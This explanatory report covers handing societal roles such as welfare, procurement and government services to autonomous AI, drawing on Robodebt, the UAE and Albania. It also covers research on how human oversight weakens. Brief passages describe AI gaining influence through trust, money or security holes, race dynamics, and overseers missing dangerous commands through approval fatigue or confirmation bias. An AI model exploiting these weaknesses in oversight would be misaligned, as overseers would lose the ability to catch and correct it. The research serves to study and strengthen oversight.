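# Delegating Societal Roles to Autonomous AI: Dependence, Concentration of Power and Restrictions on Autonomy

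## What it means to hand a societal role to an autonomous AI

Delegating a societal role to an autonomous AI means giving a computer system the authority to decide or act in a function many people depend on, such as awarding benefits, judging cases, running markets or directing the use of force. The system's autonomy is the extent to which it can choose and carry out actions without a person's approval. Governments, armies and companies have begun to delegate roles to AI, usually one part at a time.

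The question took its present form in May 2024, when *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper by twenty-five researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. They warned that companies, militaries and governments might seek an edge by "delegating key societal roles to autonomous AI systems with insufficient human oversight". They described two ways humans could lose control. In one, a system pursues goals that nobody intended and gains influence by winning people's trust, acquiring money or exploiting security holes. In the other, institutions voluntarily give AI systems influence, even if the systems don't misbehave. Once AI is faster and cheaper than staff, an institution that pays people to verify each AI decision may lose out to one that does not, so each has a reason to cut these checks.

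Bengio and colleagues asked governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of AI in key societal roles, a measure they listed alongside licensing and the power to halt development. The restrictions would apply only to exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could circumvent human control, and only until adequate protections were ready. They did not define "key societal role" or say how much oversight would be sufficient, so anyone applying their warning has to decide both.

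### Tasks, roles and authority

Deciding who owes the state money, year after year, is a role, and comparing one person's payslips with one year's benefit claims is a task within it. Whoever holds the role has to choose which cases to open, handle cases the rules don't cover, give reasons, and answer for mistakes. Software can do most of the tasks in a role while people keep the role itself, as when a judge uses it to search precedents and translate exhibits but writes the judgment.

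The line between advice and authority is harder to see, since the same output can serve as either. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody reacts. The system is advising if the case waits until an official picks it up, but it has authority if the letter goes out or the payment stops unless somebody steps in, whatever the organisation chart shows. An official who must sign four hundred recommendations a day has little authority in practice, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces it further.

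A system can hold a lot of authority without being clever. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A system's agency grows with the tools it can use. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised.

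### Dependence and concentration of power

Handing a societal role to an autonomous AI can create two distinct problems, dependence and concentration of power. Society depends on the system when withdrawing it would cause serious harm because no adequate substitute is ready. Power becomes concentrated when control over decisions or force shifts to fewer people, and fewer others can refuse or correct them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, also separates related risks. It lists the delegation of key decisions, with the loss of human control that may follow, under human-computer interaction, and the centralisation of power under socioeconomic harm.

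Dependence and concentration of power can each occur without the other. Suppose a hundred towns each buy a different system to run their water supply and let their engineers go. Every town is now dependent, but nobody has gained power over all hundred. Now suppose a ministry routes all benefit decisions through one system that answers to the minister, but keeps a trained office that could take the work back within a week. The service would survive the loss of the system, so there is little dependence. But while the system is running, no official stands between the minister's instructions and the claimants, which concentrates power in the minister. The two problems need different remedies. Spare staff and rehearsed procedures reduce dependence, but they do not enable anyone to refuse the minister's instructions.

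### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines and to the car industry's levels of self-driving. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Feng and colleagues define each level by what the user still does. The benefits office example in the table was added for this report.

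| Level: the user as | What the user does | What the user can control | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The whole workflow | An officer asks for a summary of a claim, then decides it |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan and take over any step | The agent gathers records while the officer interviews the claimant |
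| 3. Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Can comment, pause and request changes, but perhaps not take over | The agent works through the claims and asks how to treat an unusual household |
| 4. Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Can approve or reject that action | The agent decides claims and asks for a signature before it stops a payment |
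| 5. Observer | Reads activity logs | Has an emergency off-switch and nothing else | The agent decides every claim |

Feng and colleagues imagined one agent at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Only the division of labour between user and agent changed. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can build a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step. Other researchers link autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, reports that on the scale by Morris and colleagues, autonomy increases as general capability grows. The first view is more useful for anyone considering restrictions, because it implies that developers can limit autonomy without limiting capability. It does not show that they will do so when a more autonomous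 product sells better.

Some scales of AI autonomy name the AI's role and others name the person's, so similar labels can mean different things. "AI as a consultant" describes a system that acts only when a human invokes it, while "user as a consultant" describes an agent that leads the work.

An agent's level is also harder to measure than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks without help and rating it level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it fails, a standby user offers only approvals at first, then advice, then more, until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. The rating therefore reflects the agent's ability as well as its design, so if two agents have the same controls, the weaker one needs more help and is rated less autonomous.

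A lower level of autonomy does not guarantee less danger, either. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may reduce level 4 approval to "meaningless rubber stamping", and that a level 4 agent that needs only one easy approval to take a risky action is nearly as risky as a level 5 agent. The scale has two further limits when applied to societal roles. It defines the user as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI, so even a closely supervised agent may have no human supervisor. It also leaves out people who are affected by the agent's decisions but are not its users, such as a claimant whose payment stops.

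Lawyers and soldiers more often use a coarser vocabulary. A human is in the loop if they approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither. The two schemes do not correspond exactly. An approver at level 4 is in the loop for actions that trigger a request and, at best, on the loop for the rest. An observer at level 5 is on the loop while reading the logs with the off-switch in reach, but out of the loop after going home, even though the software has not changed.

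### What adequate oversight requires

Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, check, correct and stop a system in time to matter. A person's presence in or on the loop does not establish that ability. It takes five things:

- Information. The overseer can see what the system did, on what data and by what rule, and can find out what happened to the people concerned.
- Competence: enough knowledge of the role to recognise a wrong answer without the system's help.
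- Time to look at a case before the harm occurs, which depends on how many cases each overseer has.
- Authority to stop the system, and not just to report on it, without needing the consent of those who profit from its running.
- A way for the people affected to learn that a decision exists, to understand it and to have someone else review it. Errors invisible from the inside often show up here first.

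An official inquiry supports the first and last items. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated Australia's automated welfare debts, recommended that wherever government automates decisions, there should be a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit such systems.

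None of the five can replace another. For example, an expert who has full information but no power to halt anything can only write memos, as experts did several times in the Australian case.

### The test applied to Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was "not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun put it in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Department of Human Services divided the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. It then compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person did not explain the difference, the system inferred an overpayment and raised a debt.

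An example shows the flaw. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and truthfully declares no income during thirteen fortnights on benefit. Their income for the year is A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden income in each of the thirteen fortnights without work. But Australian law set the benefit by actual fortnightly income, so they owe nothing.

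*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the commission's overview, which describes how officials compared tax and welfare records before Robodebt. A mismatch prompted a compliance officer to check the file, contact the recipient and, if the difference remained, require the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt removed that check and treated the mismatch itself as grounds for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it with records up to five years old. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

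In June 2026, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It later promised to refund that money, paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021, and must now pay up to A$548.5 million more. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at over A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

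Missing and misleading information was a bigger problem for oversight than lack of competence. In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet submission left averaging out and stated that no new legislation was necessary. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded that it met the legal requirements. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during the drafting of the Cabinet submission and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Federal Court of Australia also saw only part of the record when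 it approved the first settlement. Its judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), found little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The case was reopened after the Royal Commission released thousands of documents.

With 20,000 notices going out each week, officers no longer had time to look into each file. This was by design, since the predicted savings depended on skipping that work.

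Recipients could appeal, but few could find out how. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, and staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Some people reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members repeatedly set debts aside because an average cannot prove what a person earned in a given fortnight. The department did not appeal these decisions. It corrected the individual cases but kept the rule in force and went on averaging for everyone else. Other recipients could not learn from the decisions because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings.

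In practice, ministers held the authority to stop the scheme until two women went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the proceeding before a judge could rule on income averaging. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who replied in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that in the second case, the government had raised a debt of A$2,754 against Deanna Amato, sent the letters to an old address and seized her tax refund. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and soon afterwards the government conceded Amato's case. A class action filed on the day of the announcement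 led to the settlements.

The scheme did not use AI, which limits what it can show about AI. Automation did not make the method unlawful, since staff had raised debts by hand from the same tax data in the 2015 pilots. It let the scheme run at scale and removed the officers who would have telephoned an employer. The software's central step, the averaging, worked as its owner intended. The scheme was also easier to challenge and to stop than one run by an AI model would be. An outside law professor could show in a journal article what was wrong with the averaging formula, whereas few outsiders could do the same for a model whose reasoning even its developers cannot fully trace. Nobody relied on the formula for their income, so the government could drop it with an announcement. It could not have done that with a system that decided who received a benefit each fortnight, unless it had kept people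 ready to do the work.

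## Why institutions hand over decisions

Institutions delegate decisions to AI under six main pressures: cost, speed, volume, accuracy, distrust of human officials and fear of falling behind rivals. The first four are reasons to use AI for tasks within a role, and they become reasons to give it authority once a person's check is the slowest or most expensive step left. Distrust is a direct reason to give it authority, because the purpose is to stop relying on the official's judgment. Fear of falling behind rivals makes the other pressures harder to resist.

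### Cost, speed, volume and accuracy

Suppose a benefits officer takes thirty minutes to decide a claim. If an AI agent gathers the records and drafts the decision, the officer needs only ten minutes to check the result. This cuts the office's labour by two-thirds. Checking is the only labour left, so the office can save more only by spending less time on it. Robodebt's savings were also meant to come from reducing checks.

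The same calculation applies to companies. In May 2026 Sultan Al Jaber, who runs Abu Dhabi's state oil company ADNOC, told a government retreat that the company had more than 115 AI agents working in areas such as finance, procurement and auditing. Its employees had also built 3,000 models for their daily tasks, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). These counts show how widely ADNOC uses agents, but not how many can act without approval.

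Pressure for speed works similarly. A permit might take ten days, eight for staff to collect records and two for a manager to sign. If an agent collects the records in an hour, almost all of the remaining wait is for the signature. The manager then comes under pressure to sign faster, sign in batches, or let the system issue routine permits by itself.

Much of this pressure comes from the public. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), written by a new working group of officials from several governments, observes that people expect benefits, licences and emergency services to be fast and simple. Nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI to help meet that expectation. The officials formed the group because they think agents could bring real value to public services, but that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements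 needed to keep it safe. As they describe it, a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but does not direct each step. Less supervision is therefore part of what makes agents useful, and a government that supervised every step would lose much of the speed it wanted from them.

Institutions choose which services to automate first partly by volume. Federal bodies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) select operations for AI agents based partly on the number and frequency of transactions and how many people benefit, as Middle East AI News reports in *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. They also look for clear written procedures and up-to-date data. These criteria are sensible because routine, well-documented services are the easiest to automate and bring benefits soonest. But these are also the services in which one faulty rule can affect the most people before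 anybody notices. A backlog strengthens the case for delegation, since the realistic alternative to an automated decision may be months of waiting.

One argument for handing decisions to an AI system is that it makes fewer mistakes than staff, as AI measurably has in some professional tasks. An institution that believes this has a reason to discourage its officers from overruling the system. Officers also have their own reason to comply, because one who wrongly overrules the system has more to explain than one who accepted its answer.

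An officer who is less accurate than an automated system can still improve its decisions. Suppose the system gets 5 cases in 100 wrong and the officer, working alone, would get 10 wrong. If the officer corrects 3 of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 1 good decision, 3 errors remain, fewer than either would make alone. The improvement depends on whether the officer notices the particular cases the system gets wrong, which an average accuracy score does not measure.

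### The UAE's two-year target

The UAE's national policy reflects several of these pressures. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists the aims as lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services.

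The announcement also said that during the two years the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in implementing the new standards, and their command of AI tools. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* also lists quality of implementation among the measures, so speed alone should not earn a good assessment. But a minister who studies a service and concludes that people should keep making its decisions would not clearly score well on any of these criteria.

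In May the Cabinet passed the target down to every federal body, requiring each to form a team under its minister or head to convert at least half of its services and operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The teams also set the targets and indicators for evaluating the change, so the people being assessed help define success. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, whose minister runs the programme, and the Presidential Court soon went beyond the national figure. Each plans to convert 75% and has created an award for its staff's best three agents, as TradeArabia reports in *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. Another part of the programme gave 50 federal bodies ninety days each to choose, design and begin implementing one agent-run service.

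Most of the first systems have much less authority than the April announcement promised. In May the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol describes the procurement agent as supporting procurement teams and the customer service agent as giving staff quick access to information. Both descriptions fit an advisory system. The technical support agent has a little more authority, since it manages IT services as well as assisting technicians.

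By September, the programme's first phase had covered building skills, surveying services and setting priorities. Projects submitted by the ministries were to start in the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The Cabinet approved a full strategy only on 25 November, seven months into a 24-month period. On the same day it endorsed FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run agents, and two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners. FedAI's first large public test will be Mira, an AI assistant that people will be able to use to request government services from March 2027. The Cabinet has instructed every federal body to connect its services to Mira on an approved timetable, according to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026).

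The strategy's targets are ambitious and in places hard to interpret. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. An office that already gets 60% of its decisions right cannot raise that share by 90%, so the accuracy target presumably refers to a reduction in errors or to some other measure.

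The headline target is also unclear. In April it covered "sectors and services", but by August ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) described it as covering operations, services and tasks. An agency could count a service as converted when an AI agent helps people fill in the application form, or only when the agent decides the application. The announcements between April and November don't give the share converted, and a figure would mean little without a definition of "converted".

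Officials have also changed how they describe people's role. In April Sheikh Mohammed spoke of models that "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". In June the minister in charge said that agents do not replace people, and in August a senior official, Huda Al Hashimi, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes an "Agent Control Tower" for the agents, which AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. How well this works as oversight will depend on how many decisions each reviewer has to follow and whether a reviewer can halt an agent. Experts had warned in June that the country's governance frameworks needed to move from policy documents to working controls, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*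 (2026).

### Distrust of officials: Albania's Diella

Albania's government also wanted speed, but its main argument was that human officials are corruptible. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI assistant, as minister for public procurement, which involves choosing the companies that receive state contracts. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that Rama presented Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. According to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, Diella's main responsibility would be to oversee tenders by assessing each bid independently and objectively. Doing so would have given an AI system real authority over public money.

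At the time, Diella was a chatbot that had been helping people navigate e-Albania, the state's online portal, and obtain documents since January 2025. A week after the appointment, it gave a three-minute speech to parliament from two large screens, as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. The speech included an assurance that Diella was there to help people, not to replace them. Opposition members, who believed the government would use the system to hide corruption but did not explain how, banged on their desks until the speaker cut the session short.

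*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still technically a chatbot five months later. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Charter 97, a news site, gives a more favourable account, attributing to experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations the view that Diella had already made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial by December 2025. That view is hard to reconcile with the lack of public evidence, two months later, that Diella was making decisions.

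In November 2026 the government presented a new procurement model, under which ministries can plan and make purchases through a central purchasing body. Diella delivered part of the presentation (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella in the system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, the government had promised an incorruptible minister. Rama now said that technology would support every step of the process but humans would make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026).

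Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that developed Diella, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI). In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered restrictions on senior AKSHI officials, including house arrest. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) summarises findings on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals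 against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

These are allegations, and as of August prosecutors had indicted none of the accused. The contract for developing Diella was not among the suspect tenders. But the case shows a weakness in the argument from distrust. Although a program cannot take bribes, people can bribe whoever writes it, chooses its data, sets the criteria for a good bid, or words the tender so that only one company qualifies. Delegation moves the opportunity for corruption from many procurement officers to a few people behind the system, whose choices are harder for a losing bidder to see. That could still reduce corruption overall if outsiders could inspect the system and contest its results through appeals like the entrepreneur's.

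### Fear of falling behind

At the UAE's May retreat, Omar Al Olama, the country's minister for AI, said early adopters of AI agents would lead global rankings of governance and competitiveness, while governments that fell behind risked a widening capability gap. By this reasoning, a government that expects others to use agents has reason enough to adopt them, even if it does not believe they are ready.

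*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, gave an early general version of this argument. It listed an "AI race" among four sources of catastrophic risk and argued that competition could push countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems and hand them control, "despite this being in no one's best interest". Armies might automate warfare until an accident could escalate before anyone had time to intervene. Companies might replace workers and put profit before safety until they depended on AI. The paper also suggested that natural selection among AI systems could favour selfish traits in the long run. It appeared before governments had begun to deploy agents, so it is best read as a prediction about incentives.

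An example with two competing firms shows how these incentives work. Each sells a service run by AI, and reviewing the AI's decisions costs each firm 3. A firm that drops review while its rival keeps it takes 4 from the rival, for instance by offering lower prices. Dropping review also causes expected damage of 10, of which the firm bears 2 and customers and the public bear 8. The table gives one firm's result for each combination of choices, first when it bears 2 of the damage and then when it bears all 10.

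| Damage the firm bears | The firm's choice | Result if the rival keeps review | Result if the rival drops review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep review | −3 | −3 − 4 = −7 |
| 2 | Drop review | 4 − 2 = +2 | −2 |
| 10 | Keep review | −3 | −3 − 4 = −7 |
| 10 | Drop review | 4 − 10 = −6 | −10 |

A firm that bears only 2 of the 10 should drop review whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps review, dropping it turns a loss of 3 into a gain of 2. If the rival drops review, dropping it too cuts the firm's loss from 7 to 2. The firm is 5 better off in each case, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop review. If each firm bears all 10, both should keep review. When the rival keeps review, a firm then loses 3 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. When the rival drops review, the losses are 7 and 10.

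In both results, the firm drops review if it bears less than 7 of the damage and keeps it if it bears more. This is because dropping review saves the firm 3 and improves its position against the rival by 4, either by taking business from a careful competitor or by not losing business to a careless one. Legal liability is one way to raise the amount of damage the firm bears.

The example also shows that firms may drop review even without competitive pressure. When each firm bears 2 in damage and both drop review, each loses 2 instead of spending 3 on checking, so neither has a reason to want a rule against dropping review. A monopolist with the same costs would also drop it, since it would save 3 and bear 2. Customers and the public bear damage of 16 from the two firms together.

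Competition changes the outcome when the damage a firm bears is between 3 and 7. If it is 5, a monopolist would keep review, which costs only 3. Two competitors would each drop review and lose 5, though both would have preferred to keep it and lose 3. This is the only range in which the outcome harms the competitors themselves, as Hendrycks and colleagues supposed it would, and in which the firms would welcome a rule that bound them both.

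The example fits public bodies less well. A claimant cannot take her case to a rival benefits office, so an agency that keeps its checks does not lose customers. In the UAE, the performance assessments may create similar pressure to competition, because an agency that keeps a slow review while others remove theirs risks looking slow itself. An agency may also bear little of the damage it causes. The Australian government promised refunds for Robodebt and paid its settlements only after the people it had wronged went to court.

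### Evidence against inevitability

Competition alone does not seem to decide when institutions stop checking AI. If it did, the companies that build AI should be among the first to stop, since they have the best systems and determined rivals. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

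How reassuring this is depends on why people are involved. The figure counts changes that needed a person's help, which is different from changes the company chose to have a person check. If engineers are involved mainly because the AI cannot finish the work alone, the share of changes they help with will fall as the AI improves, even if nobody decides to remove them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that handing decisions to AI is not inevitable. They distinguish progress in AI methods from adoption, which is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They also argue that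 firms have commercial reasons to keep control of AI, since a system that behaves unpredictably is usually bad for business.

Delegation has been slow in Albania and the UAE, even though both governments had strong political backing for it and announced it boldly. After more than a year, people still made Albania's procurement decisions, and after seven months the UAE was still mostly preparing. Slow adoption gives institutions time to build safeguards, but it does not weaken the incentive to drop review, and the UAE still intends to convert half of its government by April 2028.

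Their view of control conflicts more directly with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a careless firm to bear most of the damage through lost customers, lawsuits and regulation, which would put it above the threshold of 7 in the two-firm example. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to overwhelm such restraints. Each view may be right for different roles. A bank whose agent misplaces deposits will hear from its customers within hours, and many will leave. A welfare office whose agent wrongly rejects claims saves money at first, and the people it harms cannot go elsewhere or easily afford to sue. The incentive to keep people checking the agent's work is therefore likely to be weakest in public roles where the people affected have the least choice.

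## How human checking weakens once a system is trusted

An institution can resist the pressure to drop human review and still lose most of the review's value. Suppose an AI agent in a benefits office finds that a claimant has an undeclared partner and proposes to stop her payment. An officer must approve the decision before the letter goes out. Whether the officer would catch a mistake depends on how the officer reviews the proposal before approving it.

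### From the agent's output to the officer's approval

The agent shapes the decision before the officer sees anything. It chooses which records to retrieve and how to summarise them, then gives her a single proposal to accept or reject. If it missed a lease showing that the supposed partner is a lodger, she has no sign on her screen that the lease exists. The approval request may also fail to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that in 31 of them the request had shown users a command but not its effects. Permission to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but covers whatever code the script contains.

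The officer then sees the agent's answer before she has formed her own. People tend to adjust from the first figure they see instead of starting afresh, which psychologists call anchoring, and this contributes to automation bias. Public bodies often design their procedures this way. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi rates each prisoner's risk of reoffending, and an official confirms or changes the rating. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The agreement rate does not prove that officials defer too much, since they may be agreeing mostly with sound low-risk ratings. But because they change so few ratings, they are unlikely to have corrected many wrong ones.

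A heavy caseload limits what even a sceptical officer can do. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An official who must sign four hundred recommendations in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, which is not enough time to telephone anyone.

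Approving requests routinely also makes people less attentive, an effect known as approval fatigue. The AI company Anthropic measured it in Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session each and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

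Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no project of their own at risk. Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces manual approval. Its data on real users are harder to interpret, because users approve 97% of requests, which would be correct if 97% of the commands were harmless.

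Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that learns from past approvals which actions to permit may therefore treat a tired user's habit as a considered preference.

### Teachers and the wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, still found deference to AI after largely removing volume and fatigue from the task. In their preregistered experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told them that a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, and randomly varied the number of correct answers so that the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were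 right, so teachers could work out the fair mark.

The outcome was how far the teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be off by three points in either case.

| Error in the proposed mark | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
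| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label made the remaining error 22% larger when the original mark was too harsh. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, although the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Most of the remaining error was unrelated to AI, since teachers who thought they were checking a colleague still ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark, and the AI label added 0.3 points.

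Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The experiment gives this explanation some support, since teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted statistically for much of the effect. But the researchers call this evidence suggestive because they collected the ratings after the teachers had given their marks. They are also cautious about group differences. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts.

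Because the checklist was easy, the study shows that teachers deferred even when the correct answer was in plain view, but not how they would behave with ambiguous work and real students. If benefits officers share the tendency, they will correct an agent's error against a claimant less fully than a colleague's. By contrast, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

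### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

An overseer who knows less than the system has a harder job than the teachers did. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for procedures that let people check an AI more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple procedures and found no overall benefit from either.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone got 75% right, while people who could question it freely got 69%. Others also read the model's arguments for both possible answers and got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

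The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated their initial confidence, saw an answer from the later model GPT-4, researched the question online for about twenty minutes and gave a final judgement. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer.

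People with the list got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, which was not a significant difference. They would have scored 75% by copying GPT-4 every time. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. When they found no contradicting evidence, many took that as confirmation. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The list may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only 39% of its questions about the wrong answers were likely to point a layperson in the right direction.

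Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suspect that participants answered the factual questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, which can look like oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and a model is right three times in four on both those 40 and the other 60. If she copies the model on the 60, she gets 40 + 45 = 85 right, ten more than the model would get alone, without having evaluated any of its answers. She would no longer improve on the model's score once the model can also answer the 40 questions she knows.

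These null results are limited in scope. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test expert judges or more elaborate procedures, such as multi-round debates between AI systems, and they write that their findings "say little" about scalable oversight in general. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but that also gives its overseer more reason to assume that any particular answer is correct.

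### Whether overseeing an agent harms the overseer

Poor conditions could explain all of these failures, in which case a rested officer with enough time might avoid them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". By their account, using and supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

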